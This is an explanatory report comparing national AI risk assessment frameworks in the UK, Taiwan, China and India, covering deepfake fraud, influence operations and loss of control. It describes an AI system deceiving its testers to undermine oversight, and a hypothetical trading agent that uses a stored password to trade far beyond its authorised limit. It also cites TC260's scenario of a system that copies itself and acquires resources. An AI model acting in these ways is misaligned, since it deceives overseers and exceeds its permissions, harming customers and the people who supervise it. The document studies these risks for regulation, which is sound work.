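# National AI risk assessment frameworks, from deepfakes to loss of control

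## What a national AI risk assessment does

A national AI risk assessment is a government's procedure for identifying, judging and responding to the harms that artificial intelligence (AI) may cause across a country. Some of these harms are already familiar, such as fraud using faked voices and covert campaigns to sway public opinion. Others, such as the loss of human control over an AI system, may arise in the future.

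Governments assessed national risks long before they worried about AI. Police forces, disaster agencies and safety inspectors once planned separately. In the early 2000s, European governments began covering all civil dangers to their citizens in one document, which helps these bodies coordinate, according to *National Risk Assessments*, an essay from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO). An OECD study, also titled *National Risk Assessments*, compares the practice in twenty member states.

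A national AI risk assessment helps ministers decide which dangers to spend limited money on. It also assigns responsibility. In the UK government's *National Risk Register 2023* (2023), a public list of the gravest dangers to the country, each risk belongs to a department or other public body, which estimates how likely and how damaging the event would be. An assessment can also guide regulation. *人工智慧風險分類框架* (2026), the AI risk classification framework from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, sets out a procedure that other ministries should follow when they write AI rules for the industries they supervise. Governments also use risk assessments to plan for emergencies. According to *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the UK government prepares for consequences that many risks share, such as disruption to essential services, because nobody can predict exactly how a risk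 will unfold.

These uses call for different kinds of assessment. An emergency planner wants a specific event with a casualty estimate. An official who drafts rules for banks wants to know which uses of AI to restrict, whether or not they have caused harm yet.

### National and system-level assessment

A company's check of its own product is narrower than a national assessment. Suppose a bank tests software that recognises customers by their speech. The bank measures how often a cloned voice, an AI imitation of a real person's, gets past the software, and estimates how much money it might lose. Public bodies assess their own risks in a similar way. The UK government's *The Orange Book Management of Risk*, a handbook for departments and agencies, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and each organisation's board is responsible for deciding how much risk to accept in pursuit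 of them. But even if the bank's software passed its test perfectly, a customer could still lose her savings to a fraudster who rings her in her son's voice and persuades her to send the money herself. The bank's test doesn't cover that fraud because the call never goes through its software.

Some assessments cover more than a single system but less than a whole country. The *2026 NCSC AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026), from Ireland's NCSC, examines the cyber risks that public bodies take on when they deploy AI. It covers many systems, but only one kind of risk in one sector. A national assessment must also look for harms that no single organisation covers or that become serious only when added together. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) offers 25 criteria for judging a country's whole body of AI rules. Evaluators use them to check, among other things, whether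 the rules leave a major part of AI development or use uncovered without explanation, which testing a single product could not reveal.

### The steps, with one fraudulent call

The Orange Book and ISO's international standard, *Risk management* (2018), describe much the same cycle under slightly different names: identify, analyse, evaluate, respond and review. The call in the son's voice is the example throughout.

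Officials usually identify risks using a taxonomy, an ordered list of risk types to look for. They then describe the particular danger. The UK government advises its departments to separate cause, event and consequence so that nobody mistakes a symptom for the risk itself. In this example, the causes are cheap cloning tools and the recordings available on social media. The event is the transfer. The consequences include the lost savings and, if such calls become common, a loss of public trust in phone calls.

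Analysis estimates the likelihood of an event and its impact, which is the scale of the harm if it happens. The UK register gives likelihood as the chance that a scenario occurs at least once within a set period, which is two years for malicious acts. That measure suits a terrorist attack, but for a crime that happens every day it is always close to 100 per cent, so officials need to estimate the number of cases a year instead. For impact, the UK's assessors consider seven kinds of harm, including deaths and injuries, disruption to essential services and changes in public behaviour.

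Some invented figures show how the estimates combine. Suppose that, without safeguards, 20,000 customers a year would receive such a call, one in ten would pay, and each victim would lose £5,000. The inherent risk, which is the risk before any existing law or safeguard, is then 2,000 victims and £10 million in losses a year. If banks hold unusual payments for a day and thereby stop four frauds in five, the residual risk, which remains after safeguards, is 400 victims and £2 million a year.

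It matters which of the two a government reports. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs tells other ministries to judge severity on inherent risk and only afterwards examine how far existing measures cover it. This keeps a danger in view even when a good safeguard holds it down, and officials know what is at stake if the safeguard fails. The drawback is that inherent risk has to be estimated for conditions that don't exist. Nobody has observed modern banking without fraud law or payment checks, so the estimate depends heavily on which safeguards the assessor imagines removing.

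A different breakdown is common in national security. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Converging Risks* (2026), writes risk as a product:

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

In the example, the threat is the criminals' intent and tools, the vulnerability is a customer who trusts a familiar voice and a bank that pays at once, and the consequence is the loss. Because risk is the product of the three, a government can lower it by reducing whichever is easiest to change. It may be unable to remove cloning software from the internet, for instance, but still be able to slow payments down. The Federation of American Scientists says threat and vulnerability may be hard to separate for highly autonomous AI, because weak oversight of a powerful system is a vulnerability that could turn the system itself into a threat.

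Evaluation compares the result with what the government is prepared to accept and with the other risks that need its attention. Averages can mislead at this stage. A one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of losing £10 billion averages £10 million a year, the same as the unguarded fraud, but few ministers would treat the two alike, because the fraud calls for steady policing while a £10 billion loss could bring down a bank. This is a good reason to report likelihood and impact separately.

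Officials then choose how to respond to the risk. They can make it less likely, reduce its consequences, share it with someone else (through a contract, for example), forbid the activity, or knowingly accept the risk that remains. Payment delays make a deepfake scam call less likely to succeed, and a refund scheme reduces victims' losses. Legislators can also try to deter fraud with longer sentences. In May 2023, Taiwan's parliament raised the maximum sentence for deepfake fraud to seven years in prison, as Focus Taiwan reported in *Taiwan amends criminal law to curb fraud using deepfakes* (2023).

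The last step of the cycle is review, which is needed because criminals adapt and estimates become outdated. Review depends on reported cases, which many governments lack. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), by the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, covers the preparedness of 24 countries up to the end of August 2026. Fewer than 30 per cent of them had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

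The distinction between acute and chronic risks applies to all five steps. An acute risk is a distinct event that demands an emergency response, while a chronic risk builds over years and weakens society, the economy or security. Voice fraud that drains people's savings day after day is chronic, but the same technique would cause an acute event if forged recordings of a bank's directors set off a run on the bank. The UK government classes the evolving impact of AI as chronic but requires the departments that are responsible for acute risks to show how AI makes them worse.

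### Three harms that behave differently

The cloned voice is one kind of deepfake. Deepfakes are a type of synthetic media, which covers images, audio, video and text that AI has made or altered. They falsely show a real person, object or event as authentic. Because a deepfake is a tool, an assessor has to ask how people use it. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs gives examples as varied as sexual images of people who never consented, large thefts, and forged speeches by public officials.

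An influence operation is a coordinated, usually covert effort to change what a population believes or how it acts. Its organisers may use deepfakes, but they can do a great deal without them, using generated text and networks of automated accounts. The Taiwanese ministry is concerned about systematic interference in public debate, elections and policymaking, which AI has made much cheaper.

Loss of control, which comes in degrees, means that one or more AI systems operate outside human control and that regaining it is hard or impossible. A House of Lords Library briefing for a debate in January 2026 describes two routes to it. The passive route is that people stop supervising a system properly because its decisions are too fast or too opaque, or because they trust it too much. On the active route, the system itself undermines supervision, for instance by deceiving the people who test it.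 AI agents, which use software tools to plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, make both routes more likely to arise in ordinary business.

Assessors have very different evidence for these harms. Banks and police forces can count frauds. The World Internet Conference finds that criminal misuse and damage to the integrity of information have already done considerable harm, while the conditions that could trigger catastrophic risks, including loss of control, remain poorly understood. To assess loss of control, assessors therefore rely on laboratory tests, partial precursors and argument rather than records of past cases.

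The harms also differ in how easy they are to see. A fraud victim notices that the money has gone, even if she never learns that software produced the caller's voice. The people behind an influence operation try to stay hidden, and even after investigators expose them, it is hard to separate the operation's effect from that of everything else voters heard. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) notes that a genuine loss of control would become fully observable only after containment had failed, when catastrophic consequences might already be under way. The paper therefore uses contained simulations, and it acknowledges that the field needs more realistic ones. Waiting for visible cases is sensible for fraud but dangerous for loss of control. If a government relies on simulations instead, it may prepare for behaviour that would never occur outside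 the laboratory.

The loss from a single fraud is limited to what the victim can pay, although the national total may be large. An influence operation could, at worst, deprive an election of its legitimacy. There is no agreed limit to the harm from loss of control. The House of Lords Library explains that the harm would vary with the system's powers and objectives, and some experts see a threat to human existence if a system gained control of weapons or financial networks. How seriously officials take that possibility depends largely on what sort of technology they think AI is. The Federation of American Scientists describes three camps. One regards AI as largely a mirage and worries about hype, fraud and distracted policymakers. Another treats it as a powerful but manageable technology, like electricity. The third expects autonomous systems that may escape human control. Assessors from different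 camps could follow the same five steps and produce quite different lists.

Finally, the people who can prevent the harm differ from risk to risk. A government can call on banks, telephone companies, police and the courts to prevent voice fraud, and most of them are within its own jurisdiction. Influence operations concern security services, electoral authorities and social media platforms, and a democratic government has to be careful about policing political speech. In a loss of control, the system's developer or the company whose computers it runs on would probably be the first to act, and either may be abroad. The World Internet Conference recommends fitting the response to the harm. It advises quick containment where cases are frequent and spread fast, and long-term monitoring where effects accumulate. Where damage may be widespread and hard to reverse, it advises testing for dangerous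 capabilities before release and keeping the means of shutdown ready.

### How AI entered national assessments

The UK government added AI to its risk register in August 2023. It listed AI alongside chronic risks such as climate change and antibiotic resistance, but left it off the scored matrix. It gave misinformation and lost economic competitiveness as examples of what might go wrong, and promised to host the first global summit on AI safety.

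That summit met on 1 and 2 November 2023. Representatives of 28 countries and the European Union, including the United States and China, agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. They listed deceptive content among the general risks of AI. For "frontier" AI, the most capable general-purpose models, they warned of deliberate misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and feared that the same models might amplify disinformation. The signatories resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop policies in proportion to them, but they adopted no common method and accepted no binding duties. Each country could classify risks according to its own circumstances and laws.

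Governments have used that latitude. In September 2024 China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). A year later it issued a second version with a finer classification and principles for grading risks (SESEC, *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*). According to *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models made loss of control a risk that companies must assess and mitigate. In July 2025 the UK published its first separate assessment of medium- and long-term dangers, *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), which covers 26 risks. Taiwan's legislature passed a basic law on AI that December. The law requires a risk classification in line with international practice, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), and the resulting framework appeared on 7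 July 2026. A week later the UK updated its main register and added seven risks, including interference in the democratic process (Defence Online, 2026).

There are now five competing designs for a national AI risk assessment. Taiwan gives every regulator the same list of risks. China grades the risks on its list and uses it to guide technical standards. The UK scores emergencies and assesses slow-moving risks separately, while the European Union imposes separate legal duties for synthetic media and for the most capable models. The fifth design covers only harms for which there is already evidence. Supporters of these designs disagree about how much harm deepfakes and influence operations have done, how far loss of control has moved beyond theory, and whether one scale can measure both. They also disagree about what a country gains by making its framework compatible with international standards.

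## One common list of risks for every regulator

Taiwan gives all its regulators the same list of AI risks and leaves each to apply it to the industry it already supervises. The financial regulator looks for deepfake fraud and runaway software agents in banks, and the health ministry looks for both in hospitals. This approach doesn't require a new AI agency.

This design relies on existing regulators because AI mostly reaches people through services they already oversee. A banking supervisor knows how payments work, which firms cut corners and what the law allows it to do about them. A new agency would need years to learn as much. Without a common list, though, each regulator would draw up its own, probably from the complaints it had already received. Most of those lists would include fraud, but very few would include loss of control. A common list makes every regulator consider both.

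A department head at the digital ministry made part of this argument in March 2026, according to *數發部AI風險分類框架 勞動部金管會等4部會擬先檢視*, a report on the United Daily News website (聯合新聞網). The ministry wanted to keep regulators from applying inconsistent standards, and the list would not bind companies directly. Chang Li-ching, a law professor who promoted the AI law, argues in 聯合新聞網's *讓風險治理變得清晰！AI基本法 要成為企業加速器* that a shared national language of risk also helps businesses, because they can judge a product before they launch it. In Chang's view, uncertainty about the legal limits is what really slows AI development.

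### The legal basis

Three articles of the AI Basic Act, in force since 14 January 2026, support the list. Article 5 requires the government to prevent AI uses that harm people's lives, bodies, freedom or property, that damage social order, national security or the environment, or that break existing law through bias, false advertising, misinformation or forgery. It also requires clear warnings on any product that a sector's regulator finds to be high-risk after consulting the digital ministry.

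Article 16 requires Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs to produce the risk classification framework that each sector's regulator must follow when writing rules. Under Article 17, the government must settle who is liable when high-risk AI does harm and create a system of remedies, compensation or insurance for victims.

These duties fall on the government. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, notes that the Act places no obligations on the private sector. Tseng and Cheng's *MODA Establishes the Artificial Intelligence Risk Classification Framework* explains that, for now, the framework doesn't either. It will affect a bank, for example, only when the financial regulator turns its findings into rules. Regulators have until 13 January 2028 to amend laws that conflict with the Act and to fill the gaps they find.

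### Twenty subtypes in three groups

Regulators follow four steps. They inventory the AI uses in their industry, identify the risks of each use, assess how severe the harm could be, and decide how to respond. They use the common list in the second step. Its 20 subtypes are much like those in the MIT AI Risk Repository, an American catalogue of AI risks.

Group A covers eight flaws in the design of AI systems: security holes, opacity, behaviour that departs from human intent, dangerous capabilities, privacy violations, infringement of intellectual property, discrimination, and false or misleading output. Group B covers six problems that arise when people use a system: over-reliance, loss of human autonomy, illegal content, fraud and deepfake abuse, cyberattacks, and unauthorised behaviour by AI agents. Group C covers six effects on society and the environment: reckless competition between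 companies or states, concentration of power, inequality and worse jobs, damage to the value of human creative work, environmental harm, and cognitive warfare, the ministry's term for large-scale manipulation of public opinion.

Six of these subtypes cover deepfakes, influence operations and loss of control. The descriptions and examples below come from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs.

| Subtype | What it covers | Examples of severe harm |
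|---|---|---|
| B4: fraud and deepfake abuse | Voice imitation, deepfake video and automated content tools are now common. Criminals can use them to fake identities or footage for fraud, extortion or the manipulation of opinion. | Forged remarks by officials that affect the work of government; intimate images shared without consent; theft of large assets |
| C6: cognitive warfare and information sovereignty | AI makes mass manipulation much cheaper. Generated text, automated accounts and deepfakes can systematically disrupt public debate, elections and policymaking, and erode trust in democracy. | Distorted democratic decisions; deaths caused by false emergency instructions; market panic |
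| A3: behaviour that departs from human intent and social values | Badly set goals can lead a system away from what its developer intended or what society accepts, with unexpected results that are hard to correct. | Systematic violations of personal dignity; damage to public ethical standards |
| A4: dangerous capabilities | A system may be able to deceive, manipulate, acquire resources or develop new abilities. Designers may build these abilities in, or the system may develop or learn them. Misuse or loss of control could then cause damage on a large and unpredictable scale. | Help in obtaining controlled dangerous materials; industrial accidents; paralysis of the national payment-clearing system; regional conflict |
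| B2: loss of human autonomy | People hand important decisions to AI, or a system makes decisions that weaken human control, and people lose the capacity to judge for themselves. | Covert steering of people's votes, medical choices or major financial decisions |
| B6: unauthorised behaviour by AI agents | An agent with incomplete goals or in a changed environment drifts from its instructions, and may gain access beyond its authority. Several agents may set one another off faster than people can intervene. | Entry into government systems; dangerous commands in hospitals or factories; unauthorised trades with heavy losses; cascading service failures |

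The ministry spreads "loss of control" over the last four rows rather than giving it its own entry, which makes it easier for an ordinary regulator to handle. A hospital inspector without a view on whether AI will escape human control can still check whether a scheduling agent has access to the drug cabinet. But one serious failure may look like several moderate ones. An agent that deceives its testers, gains extra access and pursues a goal nobody gave it would appear under A4, B6 and A3, and the form has no line for the combination. The examples are also far less severe than the threat to human existence that some experts fear.

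### From a possible harm to a legal duty

At the third step, regulators ask whether a use of AI could cause severe harm. They judge its inherent risk, which is the risk before any safeguards. The harm only has to be possible, so the rule suits loss of control, which has no long record of cases.

The harm must threaten at least one of six interests: national security, fundamental rights, safety of life, property, social order or the natural environment. Fundamental rights include liberty, privacy, equality and the rights in human rights treaties that Taiwan has made part of its own law. Officials must also consider how vulnerable disadvantaged groups are. The ministry gives examples of severe harm but no thresholds, such as a number of deaths or a sum of money, so one regulator could treat a NT$10 million fraud as severe while another did not. The ministry recommends that experts from several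 fields discuss difficult cases.

The possible answers are "yes", "no" and "hard to judge yet". A regulator that answers "hard to judge yet" must monitor the use, collect data and comments from those it affects, and assess it again at the next inventory. The ministry wants regulators to notice a growing risk early instead of waiting for confirmed harm. This is a reasonable way to handle uncertainty about new kinds of agent, but the framework doesn't limit how many times a regulator may repeat that answer, and the duties for high-risk AI don't apply in the meantime.

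If the answer is yes, the use is legally high-risk. The regulator must then require warnings from the companies it supervises, and the government must settle who is liable and arrange redress for victims. Regulators may add other measures, including approval before launch, impact assessments, outside audits and records of what the system did. If the use threatens the interests protected by Article 5 and no current technique can control the risk, the regulator must restrict or ban it under the laws it administers. The ministry also tells regulators to consider what the public would lose if an industry did not adopt AI, so that they don't always default to caution.

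### A forged minister on the official form

Suppose a forged video shows Taiwan's finance minister announcing a freeze on bank withdrawals. The form starts from a use of AI in an industry, so officials might enter an app that makes videos with any face and voice, because they can't enter just "forged video". In the first part of the form, they describe the app's purpose, its technology and the people it affects: the developer, the platforms that carry the videos, the minister, and anyone who might believe the announcement.

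They then go through the 20 subtypes. They tick "yes" for fraud, deepfake abuse and cognitive warfare, the last because networks of fake accounts could spread such a video. They mark unauthorised agent behaviour as "not applicable" because the app doesn't act on its own. A "no" would mean that the risk is conceivable in this setting but too slight to assess further.

The app is high-risk because, without any safeguards, it could cause severe harm. The ministry's examples under national security include a forged statement by an official that affects the work of government, and a run on the banks would also threaten property and social order.

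The officials wait until this stage to enter existing measures, such as the longer sentences for deepfake fraud that parliament passed in 2023. They rate the coverage as sufficient, partial, insufficient or non-existent. "Partial" seems right here, since a fraud law does little to stop somebody who wants to cause panic rather than make money. The officials therefore have to propose a further measure, perhaps compulsory labels on AI-made video, and state how much it would reduce the risk and whether it would hold back innovation.

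Labels would help when law-abiding people use the app. A criminal who runs a freely available model on a home computer will not label the video, and there may be no supervised company to warn the public or compensate the victims. In that case, the regulator would have to act through the platforms that carry the video.

### A trading agent that exceeds its authority

Suppose a brokerage offers its customers an AI agent that is allowed to trade up to NT$100,000 a day. One morning, prices fall sharply. The agent, whose goal is to protect a customer's savings, finds a stored password, borrows against her account and trades NT$3 million.

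Taiwan's Financial Supervisory Commission would complete this form. It would tick "yes" for unauthorised agent behaviour, and for behaviour that departs from human intent, because the agent pursued a legitimate goal in a way that neither the brokerage nor the customer wanted. If the password was poorly protected, the Commission would also tick the subtype for security holes.

People could disagree about whether one customer's loss is severe. But thousands of agents might react to the same fall in prices, and each agent's trades might set off more trades by the others. The ministry lists large losses from unauthorised trades as a severe harm to property, and a chain reaction among agents as a severe harm to social order. The Commission would have good reason to answer "yes".

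The Commission could list its 2024 guidelines on AI in finance as an existing measure. Chambers describes these as administrative guidance, so "partial" is again a fair rating. New rules might require the trading limit to be set in the brokerage's own systems, where the agent can't change it, and require a record of every action and an outside audit. Under Article 17, the government would also have to decide whether the brokerage, the agent's developer or the supplier of the underlying model pays for the loss.

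If the agent could only suggest trades for the customer to approve, the Commission might answer "hard to judge yet". It could then collect data on how often customers approve suggestions without reading them, to learn whether human approval is a real safeguard.

The form works better for the trading agent than for the deepfake of the minister, even though loss of control is usually considered the harder risk to govern. The Commission can inspect the licensed company that owns the agent and order it to change its systems, but whoever made the deepfake may be anonymous and abroad.

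### The first round of assessments

By 9 September 2026, an online version of the form contained 147 uses of AI, some involving agents, according to 聯合新聞網's *數發部AI風險檢核系統 協助各部會盤點法規調適*. Eight ministries and commissions, including those for finance, health, justice and labour, aim to finish the four steps by the end of 2026. The digital ministry wants the government to finish its first review of existing laws by the end of June 2027.

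The labour ministry began in December 2025 and has moved fastest. It expects to publish guidance for employers in mid-December 2026, according to 聯合新聞網's *勞動部12月中旬發布 AI 勞權指引 薪資揭露門檻至少5萬元*. Employers may use AI to help assess staff, but a person must review and take responsibility for decisions on promotion, appraisal and transfer. This addresses an everyday form of the loss of human autonomy. The guidance is a modest result, but it required no new statute or agency. It carries no penalties of its own and mainly helps companies obey existing labour and privacy laws.

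### India's shorter list

India has adopted a looser version of the same design. The *India AI Governance Guidelines*, which the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology published in November 2025, list six categories of risk: malicious use (including deepfakes), bias and discrimination, transparency failures, systemic risks, loss of control, and threats to national security. The guidelines rely on existing laws and sector regulators, with an inter-ministerial group to coordinate them and an AI Safety Institute to give technical advice.

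India and Taiwan differ on how much evidence a regulator needs. Taiwan's regulators may classify a use as high-risk because severe harm is possible. India's guidelines call for a risk framework based on evidence of harm in India, and for a national database of AI incidents to help supply that evidence. There is a good argument for using local evidence, since a list from abroad could easily miss harms related to India's many languages and heavy use of mobile payments. But an incident database will record many deepfake scams long before it records a serious loss of control. Unless officials also accept laboratory tests as evidence, loss of control could remain on the list for years with no rule to address it.

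India already has binding rules on deepfakes. In February 2026 the government amended its rules for online platforms to cover synthetic audio and video that people could mistake for the real thing. Services that help users make such material must label it and attach data that helps trace its origin. Large social media platforms must ask users to declare synthetic content and check those declarations. When a court or the government orders the removal of unlawful content, a platform has three hours to comply, down from 36.

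These rules apply to every platform, whatever the subject of the video. That makes sense because deepfakes of bank directors and film stars reach the public through the same few companies, and it would be wasteful for the banking and film authorities to pursue them separately. India's guidelines rely on sector regulators for most other risks, but India did not leave deepfakes to them.

### What the list leaves undecided

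Taiwan's form has no column for probability, so a fraud that happens every day and an accident that might happen once in a century can both receive a "yes". With 147 uses and 20 subtypes, the online system already has room for 2,940 separate answers, but a finance minister would struggle to tell from them which risk most deserves money.

Deputy digital minister Hou Yi-hsiu defends the omission in 聯合新聞網's *「AI 風險分類」線上檢核系統 數發部攜手八大部會年底完成*. Hou says Taiwan classifies risks instead of grading them because ministries deal with such varied uses of AI that no single scale could set the right duties for all of them. The form does give a rough order of priority, since regulators are meant to deal first with severe harms that existing measures don't cover. Officials also don't have to invent a probability for loss of control. This defence is convincing for a regulator drafting rules for trading agents,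 which has to know what could go wrong and who could prevent it, but it is much weaker for a government dividing a budget between fraud police and AI testing.

The ministry has ranked some risks outside the framework. Thirty experts scored the dangers of AI to children, human rights and gender equality, and deepfakes came in the top three for each, according to 聯合新聞網's *AI應用兒少、人權與性別影響評估 專家示警深偽風險高*. At a separate meeting, experts advised treating 12 of 18 risks to children as high-risk. The 12 included a present crime, deepfake extortion, and a dangerous capability, AI systems' ability to manipulate or deceive children. The ministry stressed that the rankings were for reference and did not legally classify any use of AI as high-risk. Still, they show that Taiwan could add expert scores to its list without giving up the list.

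The framework also excludes military uses, which it leaves to defence law. This is understandable, because civilian regulators lack the secret information they would need to assess weapons. But some of the most serious loss-of-control scenarios involve weapons, so a national risk assessment that omits them is incomplete. To compare military and civilian risks, the government would need a separate defence assessment and someone with access to both assessments.

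General-purpose models are a more serious problem, because the form starts with the uses of AI in one industry and a general-purpose model may serve every industry at once. If such a model can deceive its testers, the financial regulator will see only the trading agent built on it, and the health ministry will see only the hospital assistant. Each may reasonably expect the other, or the digital ministry, to examine the model itself. Chambers reports that no agency leads enforcement of rules on AI technology in Taiwan.

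Article 17 also leaves a gap, because its rules on liability and redress don't apply to research and development before a system goes into use, unless the developer is testing it in real conditions. A model that escaped from a closed laboratory test could therefore do damage before any regulator had reason to fill in a form.

Supporters of the design can reply that Taiwan has other ways to deal with dangers that cross sectors. The Act creates a national AI strategy committee under the premier, which must hold an emergency meeting after a sudden or major event. The government can also assign responsibility quickly. In July 2026, the vice-premier ordered the digital ministry to set up a task force on the cyber risks of advanced AI. It first met on 6 August, and the ministry published a policy on 4 September, as 聯合新聞網's *鄭麗君：以AI對抗AI 各部會儘速資安體檢* recounts. But ministers gave this danger its own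 team within days of the framework's publication, which suggests that sector regulators with a common list were not enough to handle it. A similar team for general-purpose models would close much of the gap, although it would nearly be the new agency that the design is supposed to make unnecessary.

Regulators may rate risks too low. A high-risk finding creates work for them and costs for the industry, and many ministries are expected to promote the industries they supervise. Some agencies may not see the danger. 聯合新聞網 reports that the digital ministry is using questionnaires, workshops and individual advice to correct early problems, including a lack of risk awareness.

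In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit, which checks government spending and performance, examined the use of AI in central government. Seventy public bodies reported 433 AI systems and had not assessed the risks of more than half of them. The auditors also warned that agencies had an incentive to understate the risk class of their own systems, because a higher class brings stricter requirements. Taiwan's regulators should be more impartial, because they mostly judge other organisations' systems. But Taiwan's Act also requires public bodies to assess the AI they use in their own work, which gives them the same incentive as the Dutch agencies.

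The common form offers some protection. A regulator can't excuse a low rating by pointing to existing safeguards, and it has to give an answer for all 20 subtypes, so a suspicious "no" is at least on record. If the financial and health regulators give opposite answers about similar agents, the digital ministry can ask them why, but it can't impose an answer. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *AI Risk Taxonomy and Assessment Framework*, a short official summary in English, leaves final power and responsibility with each sector's authority. Neither the Act nor the framework requires regulators to publish their completed forms. Publishing them would be an easy improvement, because it would let consumer groups, researchers and rival companies challenge a low rating before anyone was harmed.

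## A graded list that feeds technical standards

China also keeps a broad list of AI risks, but unlike Taiwan, it grades them on a five-level scale and turns parts of the list into technical standards. Chinese officials want stricter safeguards at higher levels because it would be wasteful to guard a shopping assistant as heavily as an agent that runs a chemical plant, even though both may make things up. They want standards because an engineer can build or test very little from the instruction "keep AI under human control", while a standard can specify who must be able to stop a system and how quickly.

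### Three versions in three years

TC260 published its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and has revised it every September since. The committee works under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. China's national computer emergency response centre organised the drafting of version 2.0, according to the official announcement translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that universities, research labs and companies including Alibaba and Huawei contributed. Version 3.0 appeared on 14 September 2026 (新华网, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布*, 2026).

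The framework isn't binding. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a law professor in Beijing, describes version 3.0 as a benchmark that regulators may follow. Ignoring it is not itself illegal, but a company that does so may violate rules or mandatory standards on the same subjects.

Geopolitechs compares version 1.0 to a declaration and version 2.0 to an instruction manual. Version 2.0 added a third class of risk, covering wider effects on society and the environment, to the two in version 1.0. The first version only suggested grading AI systems by their features, functions and uses, as DataGuidance explains, while the second set out criteria and levels. TC260 also reorganised its safety advice, which in 2024 had separate sections for developers, service providers and users. The 2025 advice has more than 30 measures, arranged by stage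 from research through deployment to daily use.

### Where the harms fall in version 2.0

Inherent risks are flaws in the technology itself, such as opaque reasoning or poisoned training data. (Taiwan's ministry uses "inherent risk" in a different sense.) Application risks arise when people use AI badly or maliciously. Derivative risks are the broader consequences of mass adoption, including lost jobs and heavy demand for electricity.

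TC260 classes deepfakes as an application risk. In version 1.0, it already warned that realistic images and audio could mislead people and defeat face and voice recognition. Its application risks also included "cognitive warfare," the use of fake news and social media bots to shape public values and decide what people discuss online.

Knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons belongs to the same class. Version 2.0 calls this danger a "loss of control" over knowledge, which is unrelated to AI escaping human supervision. It warns that models learn the basics of such weapons from their training data, and that terrorists could learn more from systems that look up documents as they answer. It recommends keeping sensitive material out of the training data.

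According to Sheehan and Singer, Version 2.0 was also the first authoritative Chinese document to discuss the risks of open models, which anyone can download and modify. A flaw in a popular model could spread to every product built on it, and criminals could retrain the model for their own purposes. Version 2.0 proposes only to "strengthen" the assessment of how flaws spread, which would not stop a criminal who already has a copy. Sheehan and Singer find the proposal unsatisfying.

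Version 1.0 placed loss of control over AI among the ethical risks of AI applications, and version 2.0 made it a derivative risk. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) reports that the drafters imagine a sudden leap in intelligence, after which a system acquires resources, copies itself and competes with humanity for control. Classing this with unemployment as a side effect of mass adoption is odd, because a system could escape from a laboratory before anyone had adopted it.

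TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) presents the danger as nearer than earlier versions did. Its preface says AI already shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating pace, and raises the question of whether people will still be able to predict and direct it. Agents and robots now have their own entries among the application risks, according to *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고* (2026), a Korean commentary in OhmyNews.

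### Grading a deepfake app and a plant operator

Version 2.0 has three grading criteria, which SESEC translates as "application scenarios, level of intelligence, and application scale". The five levels are low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious risk.

Under TC260's draft guide *人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026), which the committee released for comment in January, an organisation planning to use AI first uses the framework to identify the risks, then grades the application. Next, it assesses the "safety capability maturity" of every company that will build or run the system. Each company's maturity level must be at least as high as the application's risk level. A company that falls short must improve or be replaced.

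A hypothetical app that puts any face and voice into a video and has 30 million users could reasonably be graded "considerable" or "major". The scenario is risky because fraudsters and rumour-mongers would want such an app, and the scale is very large. Its level of intelligence is modest, since it does only what the user asks. Because the grade applies to the use rather than the software, a film studio that used the same software to dub its own actors, with their consent, might get "low".

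Now consider an agent that adjusts valves and temperatures at one chemical plant without asking anybody. The scenario is dangerous and the agent is highly autonomous, but the scale is a single site. Sheehan and Singer call the grading system "relatively high-level", and the result depends heavily on how an assessor combines the criteria. Some invented scores out of five show the difficulty:

| | Scenario | Intelligence | Scale | Average | Product |
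|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake app | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3.7 | 40 |
| Plant agent | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3.7 | 25 |

The app and the agent tie on the average, but the app looks much riskier if the assessor multiplies the scores. Without the scale column, the agent would look much riskier than the app. Scale is a sensible measure for deepfakes, because the harm grows with the number of people who make and see them, but a poor one for loss of control, where a single system could cause a disaster. A safer rule would set a minimum grade for any system with an extreme score on scenario and intelligence, whatever its scale.

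Grades can also go out of date. The draft guide calls for annual safety tests and a check of the whole safety design whenever the scenario, level of intelligence or scale changes markedly. If the plant's managers later let the agent also order chemicals, they would have to check whether the old safeguards still worked.

### From the framework to labels and off switches

In version 1.0 of its framework, TC260 warned that people may not recognise unlabelled AI content, and recommended clear labels. Four months later it published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry out the framework. Sheehan and Singer report that the labelling standards were in effect by October 2025. The government's labelling measures require a label that people can see or hear and a hidden label in the file's data. A mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, sets out how to label content. The draft guide applies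 the measures and the standard to services that can spread public opinion, and tells operators to check that their labels work.

This is the best example of how the framework can lead to binding rules, though the framework was not the only cause. China was already regulating "deep synthesis", its term for deepfakes and similar media, before TC260 wrote version 1.0. Officials had a legal basis, a regulator and a technique that companies could use. For cases where labels are missing, version 2.0 adds a recommendation to use deepfake detection tools for government announcements and court evidence, according to Jiang.

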